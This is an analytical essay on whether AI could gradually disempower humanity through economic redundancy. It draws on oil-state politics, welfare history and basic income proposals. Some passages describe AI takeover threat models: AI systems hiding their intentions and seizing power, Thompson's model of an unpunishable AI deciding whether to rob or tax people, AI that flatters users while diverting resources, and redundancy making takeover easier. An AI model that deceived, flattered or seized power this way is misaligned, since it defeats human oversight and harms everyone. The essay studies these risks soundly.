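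Whole countries could also become economically redundant. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) describes relations between rich and poor countries changing from exploitation to exclusion. Colonial powers depended on the labour of the people they ruled, but the owners of AGI might not need poor countries' labour, markets or political cooperation. Rich people in those countries could still buy shares abroad, but the governments would have no large domestic AI companies to tax.

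The owners might also lose control of what they own. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that English landowners were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. A fortune in the wrong assets can become unimportant when the economy changes quickly. Davidson answers that AI advisers would tell owners what to buy. In a comment on his essay, Kulveit replied that income can belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has almost no say over what it collects or how the government spends it.

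These replies show how most people could become poor and how some owners could lose their fortunes to other owners, but not how humans as a whole would lose their wealth. For that to happen, AI systems would have to keep money for themselves or spend their owners' money on things the owners do not want. Another participant argued that some AI systems would earn more than their running costs, as successful companies do, and would reinvest the difference. But an AI system can legally keep its profits only if the law allows it to own property.

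Some legal scholars want the law to allow something close to that. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", a type of corporation for AI agents that could hold assets. It answers the fear of gradual disempowerment by pointing out that governments can tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs. This would work if governments were willing and able to collect the tax. But A-corps would also create large fortunes that no human controls, which Davidson's objection assumes will not exist. Harari's opposition to legal personhood for AI therefore matters more to this argument than his predictions about jobs.

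### When governments no longer need people

Drago and Laine think governments and companies care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, and they can help those in charge keep power or take it away from them. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. A Silicon Valley company does its programmers' laundry because they could easily go to a competitor. If AI brings in the money instead, the first reason disappears. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", economists' name for the poor record of many countries rich in oil or minerals.

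One reply to people who expect some jobs to remain human is that demand for human workers is not enough to preserve those jobs. Even if most parents always want a human teacher for their children, a government that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages cannot pay for them either.

Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift from taxes on people's income to taxes on AI companies. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and an oil-rich ruler still needs human soldiers and officials. The evidence from oil states is mixed, since some spend generously on their citizens.

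The need for soldiers and police restrains governments, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A government that badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from risks a coup, or an uprising that the soldiers do nothing to stop. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who avoids both problems with an army and police force of drones and robots that always obey. AI surveillance could also let a government find the organisers of a protest before it began.

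People without jobs would still have votes, as pensioners do, which is a weak point in the argument. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but decide less and less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which this goes on for thirty years, until elected representatives merely approve recommendations that no human can understand.

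Voters could still elect a government that promised to switch those systems off. In 2026, human officials, engineers and, if necessary, soldiers would carry out that decision. If AI did all of their jobs, the result would depend on whose orders the AI followed. The economic argument explains why rulers might want to ignore voters, and automating the army and the civil service could enable them to do it. That automation could happen before or after most people lost their jobs.

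### A few rulers, or none?

Davidson agrees that governments may lose their reasons to serve people whose work they do not need. He thinks this would concentrate power, because the argument does not explain how the people at the top would lose power too. By his estimate, a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. If their AI systems are aligned, they can ask for an honest forecast, learn that they are about to lose control and agree to prevent it. They would deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish anyone who broke the agreement. Cooperation can be stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma like this.

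Davidson can imagine all humans losing power even after researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment. He guesses that this is "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The number is only an opinion, from notes he called "very rough" after a couple of days on the question. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if those other outcomes had a 10 per cent chance of happening, this one would have a 1 per cent chance, which is high for a permanent loss of control by everyone. One of the paper's co-authors objected in the comments that a danger only has to be plausible enough to deserve attention, and Davidson then softened his summary.

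Kulveit replied that the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI system does roughly what its developer wants and deals tolerably well with conflicts between the developer's wishes, he thinks everyone could lose power even if all AI systems were aligned. In a much more demanding sense, "aligned" could mean that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after full reflection. He accepts that gradual disempowerment would require a failure of alignment in this second sense.

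Kulveit also doubts that a few dozen people really control large countries and companies. He thinks leaders often serve their institutions more than their institutions serve them. He expects that if the US government used AI systems loyal to the government as a whole, officials would end up approving whatever the systems decided, much as the British king approves laws. AI systems loyal to the president personally would turn the republic into a dictatorship, and he expects that citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

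Davidson asked why the officials would not foresee this and change the systems' instructions. Another participant objected to the comparison with kings, who did not lose power peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave way because they knew what could happen to them. An AI version of this history would look more like a violent takeover. Another problem with the comparison is that the kings' power passed to other humans, who had money, armies and interests of their own.

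The co-author who had objected to Davidson's summary described a more convincing route. A leader might accept an arrangement that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI would take over and pursue its own goals. Leaders who refused might fall behind those who accepted, so even cautious leaders would feel pressure to accept. This could happen even if they all understood the outcome, provided they cared more about the next hundred years than about what came afterwards.

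Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of other firms adapting their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them about the future. To keep up with competitors, people hand their affairs to systems that give them a little value but use more than 99 per cent of the resources for something else. New ideologies lead people to accept this. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. The scenario depends on AI that does not do what its owners would want, which supports his claim that misalignment matters more than redundancy.

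### Losing food, land and energy

If the owners of AI bid up the price of land and energy, people whose wages stay the same can become unable to afford food. Kulveit and colleagues add that the industries that supply people could decay. A factory that makes insulin needs enough customers who can pay, and so do the companies that deliver its chemicals and repair its machines. If most people had little money, such businesses could close one after another while data centres and robot factories expanded. Some things, including entertainment and AI companionship, might still be very cheap because they take little land or material, so people could have plenty of films but not enough to eat.

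*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how economic redundancy could kill almost everyone without anyone intending it. In this scenario, people become fond of humanoid robots, and many countries give the robots legal rights. The robots join the workforce as legal persons, become the main producers and consumers, and eventually outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. People protest, but they have neither the money nor the votes to stop it. Machines kill those who turn to violence, and most of the rest starve within a few years.

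In this scenario, robots own property and vote, and only a tiny fraction of humans still count as owners. Without those legal changes, humans would own the solar panels and could decide to leave some of the farmland alone.

Keeping everyone alive might cost those owners very little. In the earlier example, the economy produced 1,000 units, and workers earned 10 units but needed 14 for necessities. A payment of 4 units, or 0.4 per cent of output, would have kept them all alive. Real costs could be higher, because farming uses almost half of the world's habitable land and machines might compete for it. Even so, at least one owner or government seems very likely to pay, since people already give money to strangers at a much greater cost to themselves.

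One participant in the discussion of Davidson's essay was less confident, writing that governments and billionaires could easily afford to keep humanity alive but might prefer to fund a new kind of AI that imitated the best of humanity, or to move people into computer simulations to save money. Such choices are possible, but if several groups held power, humanity would survive as long as one of them chose to protect a human population.

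Some people who study the question still think extinction is likely. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Critch gave a 50 per cent chance in 2024 that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result. He placed most of this risk between 2030 and 2040, and named pollution, exhausted resources and war as possible causes of death. His estimate is also a personal judgement, and is far higher than Davidson's argument would support.

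### Would people have time to respond?

Davidson argues that people would have years to notice gradual disempowerment and act, whereas a coup or a sudden takeover by AI might succeed before anyone could stop it. They would also understand the problem better once it had started, and could use AI to help find solutions. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work on it until later.

It is uncertain how long governments would have to respond. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, points out that the process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover. Governments may also use that time badly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes governments that rush to help whichever industry is visibly collapsing and ignore the slow decline of people's role in the economy. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026)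 argues that legislatures should tax AI before governments lose their reasons to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues think time might not be enough, because the economy, the state and culture could all become worse at protecting people at once. People who lose their wages normally turn to the government, but the government would need them less than before, and the companies replacing them would have more money for lobbying and advertising. Tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to influence laws and public attitudes to smoking. Payments from the state would help, but would also make people more dependent on it. A government that tried to protect people from manipulation by AI would have to control more of what they could read and watch.

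A country that limited AI to protect its citizens could also fall behind others economically and militarily. The most powerful countries might then be the ones whose people had the least influence. Only an international agreement would avoid this, and governments would have to reach it while competing with each other.

The least familiar part of the argument is about culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, have almost died out. If AI systems produced and passed on most ideas, a belief could keep spreading however much it harmed people. An example might be the belief that machines are humanity's rightful successors and that people should step aside for them.

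*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because people's values shape how they govern the economy and the state. It cites social media algorithms as proof that this is already happening, although researchers disagree about how much those algorithms have changed people's politics.

Davidson accepts that culture could become more dangerous once it no longer has to keep people productive. But he expects humans to remain the customers, and customers do not usually pay for ideas that ruin their lives. Kulveit answers that culture also shapes what customers want, giving the example of Elon Musk, who reads and repeats posts from anonymous accounts whose owners have a tiny fraction of his wealth. Davidson replies that harmful ideas have tended to reduce Musk's influence, as one would expect if culture still favoured ideas that help people succeed.

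Davidson also asked why the connections between the three systems should make things worse. At present they mostly support people. Prosperous citizens can defend their political rights, and those rights protect their property. The connections could continue to have this effect. Kulveit and colleagues show that influence can spread from one system to another, but they don't measure whether the helpful or harmful effects are stronger. The follow-up essay *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argues that readers often accept the economic part and then avoid the rest by returning to details of the economic model. Some readers may do this, but only the economic part has detailed models behind it.

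In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a broader criticism. He thinks the gradual scenarios describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out protest movements, political conflict and people's ability to change course. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who fear losing their place to AI could resist it long before it can replace them. Jedlička calls such a break in the expected course of events a "social singularity".

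Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and regulation, and argue that AI surveillance and policing could make protest much less effective. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, but they still recommend regulation and think people can intervene in time. His criticism still gives good reason to doubt that society would move in one direction without resistance. While employers still need workers, protesters can strike, and soldiers can refuse to fire on them. Once machines do both jobs, people will have fewer ways to force a change. Resistance could also turn into serious violence, so his alternative is not necessarily peaceful.

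### How redundancy could make an AI takeover easier

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes an AI takeover as one in which AI systems seize power and leave humans disempowered. The systems have goals that conflict with ours and act to gain power, perhaps after hiding their intentions. This could happen while most people still had jobs. In gradual disempowerment, people and companies hand over power because each of them benefits from doing so. It doesn't require a plot or an AI system that wants to rule.

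The two dangers call for different precautions. An AI system that reliably obeyed its owner would not seize power from them. But David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* who used to lead a team at Anthropic, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that obedient systems would not be enough, because competition could still lead their owners to give up control.

Redundancy could also make an AI takeover more likely to succeed. An AI system that seized power in 2026 would still depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres, so it would soon stop working if it killed them. It could keep running without people in an economy that machines could maintain on their own. If AI already ran the army, the banks and the civil service, it would also have less to seize. Critch and Krueger add that people who no longer work may lose the skills and strength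 they would need to manage a crisis. They class economic displacement as a social condition that makes an AI catastrophe more likely, which matches Ord's idea of a risk factor.

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, built a formal model that shows why human usefulness matters, and revised it in June 2026. He assumes an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and is too powerful for any government to punish. It wants zinc, which people produce, and they have nowhere to flee. If the AI takes everything, it gets a large amount S at once. People then have little reason to produce more, so it gets only a small amount s in each later period. If it taxes them instead, it gets a moderate amount T every period. Let δ be the value it places on something in the next period compared with the same thing now. It will choose to tax people when

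δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, s is 20 and T is 60. The condition becomes 80δ ≥ 40, so the AI taxes people if it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. Thompson thinks an AI that could exist indefinitely would probably be patient, so it would rule as a "rational autocrat" and leave people enough to keep them productive.

Thompson also considers cases where people have more options. If several powerful AI systems compete, people can move to whichever takes the least. If an AI will have only one chance to take their zinc, they can refuse to produce more than they need until it pays them in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people cannot punish, escape or persuade to think about the future.

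In each of these cases, people are protected because they could stop producing, so redundancy would undermine the result. Thompson argues that comparative advantage would still make human output valuable to the AI, because its computing power would have better uses than mining zinc. But the farmer's horse also had a comparative advantage, and the farmer still got rid of it when its work was worth less than the cost of keeping it.

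If human output becomes a hundred times less valuable, S, s and T fall to 1, 0.2 and 0.6. Under the same formula, the AI still prefers taxing people to robbing them. But if it could earn 5 units a period by using their land and energy itself, removing them would bring in far more than the 0.6 it could collect in tax. An AI that had kept people alive only because they were useful would now have good reason to get rid of them.

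The same reasoning applies to cruel human rulers. A participant in the discussion of Davidson's essay noted that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their own citizens, and attributed this to their need for people. Fear of revolt and ordinary human sympathy may also explain it. A human ruler may still feel some sympathy for people who are no longer useful, unlike the AI in Thompson's model, which has none.

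### Which outcomes would be existential?

Extinction counts as an existential catastrophe under any definition. So does permanent, absolute disempowerment, in which the survivors could barely feed themselves and could not improve their position. Both outcomes would require either AI systems that held power independently of humans or human rulers who all refused to spare a small part of a vast economy.

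Relative disempowerment is harder to classify. Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's standard of living falls. Suppose people live comfortably forever on 1 per cent of the world's resources while machines use the rest for purposes no human values. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on how much weight one gives to comfort. Such futures fall under Bostrom's category of "flawed realization", in which a civilisation develops advanced technology but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Critch and Krueger left these cases out of their study to avoid a debate about what makes a future good enough.

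Handing decisions to AI would not always be a loss. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep humans in charge of decisions that aligned AI would make better, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. Whether the handover meets the definition depends on whether people could take the decisions back. A society that let AI run its hospitals and budgets would not have lost its future if it could replace the system after an election.

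Permanent rule by a few people can also be an existential catastrophe, even though the rulers are human and everyone else survives. A small group that kept billions of people in poverty or fear and could never lose power would meet the definition, but one that allowed free speech, shared its wealth and could lose power would not. Whether the definition covers a group that kept people comfortable but gave no later generation any say is disputed.

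AI could remove several of the threats that ended past tyrannies. Robot soldiers would not desert, and hungry or angry workers could not bring down an economy run by machines. A regime might also survive its ruler's death if AI systems continued to follow the ruler's instructions. But foreign rivals could still bring down a regime, and power is widely spread now. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Rule by a few could become permanent only if one group defeated its rivals, or if the remaining groups agreed to divide the world between them and kept to the agreement.

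## Do governments neglect people whose work they do not need?

Harari thinks 20th-century states looked after the masses because they needed workers and soldiers. History only partly supports this. Oil money, which a ruler can collect with few workers, has helped authoritarian governments stay in power since the 1970s. But some of those governments treat their citizens generously, and democracies spend large sums on pensioners and disabled people. Rulers have also starved people whose work they badly needed. The power to vote a government out or overthrow it seems to have protected people better than being useful.

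### Why rulers share money and power

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known account of how states came to depend on their people. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that European rulers spent centuries preparing for war, which required men, food and money. Seizing these by force was expensive and provoked revolts, so rulers often bargained instead. A king who wanted a new tax might have to accept a parliament that could refuse it. Over time, such bargains produced legal rights and, much later, public services.

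Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on revolution in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). A rich elite can try to end an uprising by promising to share its wealth, but it has little reason to keep that promise once the uprising is over. Giving people the vote makes the promise believable, because the majority can still set taxes after the danger has passed.

Suppose a successful revolt would be worth 30 units to the poor, who can revolt this year but not in the following nine. The elite can afford to pay them 10 units a year, but one payment is not enough to prevent the revolt, and nobody believes that the other nine will follow. If the poor had the vote and could use it to take 4 units a year, they would get 40 over the decade, so they would accept the vote instead of revolting. The elite will offer them the vote only if repression would cost more.

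Tilly's theory implies that a government no longer has to bargain with people without work if it gets its money and soldiers elsewhere. But under Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, those people can still win concessions as long as they are able to revolt.

### Does oil money weaken democracy?

Oil states allow a partial test, because a small workforce can produce most of the government's income. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. It tested whether fuel exports, as a share of a country's economy, predicted its score on a 0–10 democracy scale five years later, allowing for income, religion, earlier scores and other differences. Depending on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory,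 since farming employs many people and its profits rarely go straight to the state.

Ross then looked for the reasons and found that governments that relied more on taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic, but oil's estimated effect fell by only 17 per cent when he allowed for this. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces. Some specialists doubt that taxes matter much. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

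Comparing countries can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. One solution is to compare each country with its own past. When Ross did this, he reported in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made such comparisons in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data from 1800 to 2006. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. They concluded that at most eight of 53 states that relied on resources had suffered politically.

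Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and the money began to reach rulers. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as countries with it. Andersen and Ross also noted that Haber and Menaldo had studied the 53 states without a comparison group. Many of those states became more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress.

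Later work mostly supports Andersen and Ross. Ranjit Lall reached the same conclusion after using statistical methods to fill gaps in the data. Prichard, Salardi and Segal used better records of government revenue in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), and traced the effect to where governments get their money rather than to resource wealth itself. This suggests that a country could have a rich AI industry without political harm if its government still relied on its people for revenue.

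The most telling evidence comes from countries whose oil is running down. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) followed 36 countries before and after their oil production peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 13 points where the peak came after 1980. Government revenue fell, while protests became more common and elections more competitive. Scores had not been rising faster than the trend before the peak, so these countries were probably not already becoming more democratic for some other reason. They were still much less democratic than countries without oil.

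Schmoll and Swenson write in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that scholars still disagree about whether oil harms democracy in general, but that substantial evidence shows it stabilises authoritarian rule. Established democracies seem to cope better. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* reports that a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries found that large oil discoveries made leaders more secure only where democracy was weak.

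A natural experiment in Brazil gives similar evidence. A 1997 law shares out royalties from offshore oil by a formula based on geography, population and the oil price, so local politicians cannot influence how much they get. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, studied about 950 municipalities and found that the money helped sitting politicians win re-election where institutions were too weak to hold them to account. Those politicians no longer needed local people's taxes but still needed their votes, so they spent the money on hiring more public employees and running bigger campaigns.

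### Welfare without a vote

Dictators with oil money vary widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 in resource income per person per year between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle keeps the oil money, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109.

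*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) argues that oil rulers provide welfare when they fear a revolution. Oman's Sultan Said refused to share his new oil wealth, and in 1968 he budgeted 75 per cent of spending for defence and 0.8 per cent for education. "This is why you lost India, you educated the people," he told British diplomats. By 1970 left-wing rebels were threatening to take over the whole country. His son Qaboos deposed him with British support and increased the number of schools from three to 68 in three years.

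To see whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog looked at oil states around the world where a mass movement tried to seize the central government. They compared each with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same trends beforehand. Over the next 15 years, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than the comparison predicted, and access to health care became more equal. Separatist movements had no such consistent effect, perhaps because better public services do not satisfy people who want their own country. Countries without oil did not respond this way either, probably because they could not afford to.

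Repression also increased after these threats, so rulers were spending on both schools and soldiers. Oman's rebels had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government was still providing generous services more than 40 years later. This is evidence against the idea that rulers abandon people as soon as they safely can, though cutting services might have given a new opposition a cause to organise around.

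The Gulf monarchies show that people can receive generous welfare while having little political voice. Kuwaitis pay no income tax, receive free health care and education, and mostly work for the state. They also had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir suspended it for up to four years. The government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. Most of the benefits depend on citizenship, and those who lost it had no parliament to defend them.

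Norway has even more oil wealth to share, but its people control it. The country was a stable democracy with an honest civil service when companies found oil there in 1969. Its government saves most of the revenue in a national fund, and parliament decides how to spend the small part withdrawn each year. The political scientist Terry Karl attributes this to the strong institutions and wealth Norway had before the oil. *Oil discoveries and democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) also supports the view that the effect of a discovery depends on the institutions already in place.

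Norway's democracy survived its oil windfall, but this is weak evidence about how governments treat people whose work they do not need. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay substantial taxes on their wages, so the government never stopped needing their work.

Foreign workers in the Gulf are a bigger problem for the theory that usefulness protects people. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of its work, from construction to nursing. They cannot vote, and they receive few of the benefits that citizens do, although the state needs their work far more than it needs citizens' work. Qatar's economy would collapse without them, but an employer can replace any one of them, and the police can deport anyone who organises a strike.

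### Mass armies, taxes and the vote

Harari's claim about soldiers has better support. In a 2012 study of inheritance taxes in 19 countries from 1816 to 2000, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that top rates rose sharply when countries fought wars with mass armies. Giving more people the vote had little effect by itself. They found a similar pattern for income taxes in *Taxing the Rich* (2016). In the United States, for example, the top rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918.

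Their explanation is fairness. When the state forced ordinary men to fight while factory owners profited from the war, people demanded that it tax the rich more heavily. Governments also needed the money, but earlier wars with smaller armies had been expensive too without leading to such high taxes on the rich.

Military service has also helped people win the vote. Britain gave it to nearly all men and many women in 1918, and the United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. But Prussia conscripted men for a century while giving richer taxpayers more weight in its elections, and New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any such war.

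Mass armies have since become less useful. Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concluded that railways had made huge armies possible and that precise modern weapons had made them less necessary. If states cared for people mainly as soldiers, they should have begun to neglect people once conscription ended. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and by 1988 it had cut its top income tax rate from 70 to 28 per cent.

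Yet social spending in the average OECD country rose from roughly 15 per cent of national income in 1980 to about 20 per cent in 2019, partly because populations aged. The rich paid lower tax rates, but governments kept supporting everyone else. They had lost one reason to do so, but they still depended on people's work, taxes and votes.

### Why states built schools

Governments might provide mass schooling because they need skilled workers or because democracy makes them serve the poor. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan tested the second explanation in a 2021 study, using data on 109 countries over 200 years. On average, state-run primary schooling began about a century before democracy. In three-quarters of the countries that became democratic, most children already had access to a primary school, and democratisation made little or no difference to average enrolment.

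In another study, from 2022, Paglayan argued that rulers often built schools to teach obedience. Governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary education after internal conflict frightened them. After Chile's civil war of 1859, for example, the government expanded schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Paglayan's work to argue that states educate their citizens because they depend on them. Her evidence supports the narrower claim that states depended on people's obedience, whether or not they needed their skills. A government that feared unrest might therefore keep schools open even if no employer wanted the graduates. But it would have less reason to do so if AI surveillance and robot police could keep order more cheaply. Schools designed to teach obedience also might not serve the children well.

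### Who protects pensioners and disabled people?

Public pensions cost nearly 8 per cent of national income in the average OECD country, and most of the people who receive them will never work again. Many disabled people without jobs also live on state support. This spending would be hard to explain if governments served only people whose work they needed.

Whether governments neglect people whose work they do not need depends partly on whether those people vote. Since 2011, British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by whichever is highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5 per cent. From 2016 to 2020, they froze most benefits for people of working age. Pensioners are much more likely to vote than young adults, so upsetting pensioners is riskier for politicians.

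But the freeze did not apply to the main benefits that cover the extra costs of disability, although disabled people have much less electoral power than pensioners. Dictatorships pay pensions too. The economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies did not spend noticeably more on pensions than similar non-democracies. Otto von Bismarck introduced one of the first national pension schemes in 1889, hoping to draw German workers away from socialism.

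Workers also have reasons to support spending on people who do not work. A 45-year-old nurse whose taxes fund pensions does not have to support her parents alone, and she expects to draw a pension herself. She might also need support if she became disabled. Much of this spending is therefore insurance that workers buy for themselves and their relatives, and they can defend it with strikes as well as votes.

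Moral beliefs are harder to measure, but surveys show that they are consistent. In a 2006 study of 23 European countries, the sociologist Wim van Oorschot found that people were most concerned about the old, followed by the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and finally immigrants. He argued that people judge those in need partly by whether they are to blame for their situation, belong to the same group and have contributed.

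If AI left no jobs for anyone, nobody could blame a person for being out of work, which should increase sympathy. But people born after the last jobs disappeared would never have paid into the welfare system, unlike most pensioners, who worked for decades. The owners of AI might also stop thinking of everyone else as part of their group.

Moral beliefs can fail to protect people who have no political power. In 1940 and 1941, Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill patients in gas chambers. Propaganda called such people "useless eaters", and the doctors who selected victims considered whether patients could work. After Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned the killings from his pulpit in August 1941, Hitler halted the gassings, but staff went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Relatives and churches had slowed the killing, but Germans could no longer vote the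 government out or read a free press.

That is the clearest case of a state killing people because it considered them useless. But being useful did not always protect people, since Stalin and Mao depended on peasants to grow food and still let millions of them starve.

If nobody's work were needed, family ties to workers would no longer protect anyone. The few people who ran or owned the machines would have relatives, but most people would not be among them. Moral beliefs could survive, but they would have to depend less on what people have contributed. The right to vote could also protect people, if both machines and officials obeyed election results.

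### When a government needs nobody

Even the most repressive states have needed soldiers and police, who usually had families and neighbours among the rest of the population. When mass protests began in Tunisia in December 2010, the army declined to save the president, who fled within a month. Bahrain came closer than most states to removing such ties. When an uprising began there in February 2011, the monarchy had already recruited many of its police from abroad and from outside the Shia majority that led the protests. It also called in troops from Saudi Arabia, and the uprising failed. Robot police would have even fewer ties to protesters than these forces had.

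The oil evidence may therefore understate the danger from AI. Oman's rulers began to provide welfare because they feared rebels, who would be much less of a threat to a government with AI surveillance. There might also be no equivalent of the shift towards democracy after oil production peaks, since income from AI need not run out.

Norway's experience is more encouraging. It had working courts and a parliament before its oil money arrived, as rich democracies would before any wealth from AI. Welfare programmes have also often outlasted the threats that prompted them. But every government so far, including Norway's, has needed people to collect taxes, fight wars and carry out its orders.

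## What have trials of basic income shown?

A government that no longer needed its people's work could still send them money, and the best-known proposal for this is universal basic income. In trials, the payments have not changed most recipients' working lives. In the strongest American trial, people worked slightly less and felt better only for the first year, while in Kenya the money helped people start businesses. But every trial took place in an economy that still needed workers, so the results are weak evidence about people who would have no other income.

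### Who proposes it as an answer to AI

In April 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that the best answer to job losses from AI was a "universal high income", paid by cheque from the federal government. He expected no inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods and services much faster than the money supply, according to The Washington Times (2026). Widerquist, a scholar who has long supported basic income, calls that prediction possible but naive in a reply titled *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*.

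Musk's post did not specify an amount or make clear who would qualify. If only people who had lost their jobs to AI received the cheques, the scheme would be closer to unemployment benefit than to a universal income, and officials would have to decide which job losses AI had caused. Musk repeated the idea at the White House in September, when he said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone better medical care than he gets. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* that a reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk answered that jobs have always changed.

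Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped pay for the best American trial, but said in an April 2026 interview that he no longer believed in basic income as strongly as before. He still thinks a fixed payment can be useful, but now puts more weight on people sharing in the gains from AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*.

In October 2026, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, kept basic income under discussion as a response to AI's effects on the labour market, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026). He also called for a tax on revenue from AI, according to ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026). He does not think money alone would be enough, because people "can't simply stay at home watching videos endlessly without going mad", according to osna.fm.

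Chancellor Friedrich Merz is more guarded. At the government's Digital Summit in early November, a journalist asked him whether Germany would need a basic income if AI took people's jobs. Merz said he had been reserved about the idea for years and saw many disadvantages, but he expected AI to change work so fundamentally that politicians would have to think about such questions in the coming years, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze*. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, an article for the Basic Income Earth Network, takes this to mean that basic income deserves serious consideration. That is a generous reading, although Merz did not reject the idea outright, as his party usually does.

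The economist Ioana Marinescu gave Fortune (2026) a practical argument for basic income. Unemployment insurance depends on past work, so it does little for people who have a short work history or have been out of a job for a long time. A graduate who has never had a job may get nothing from it, and AI's clearest effect on jobs so far has been on the hiring of young people.

### What Americans did with $1,000 a month

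The trial that Altman helped fund ran in Illinois and Texas from 2020 to 2023. The non-profit laboratory OpenResearch organised it, and Altman and OpenAI contributed more than $24 million, according to Ms. Magazine's *The Results of the Biggest Study on Guaranteed Income Programs*. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; revised September 2025) analysed the trial's effects on work.

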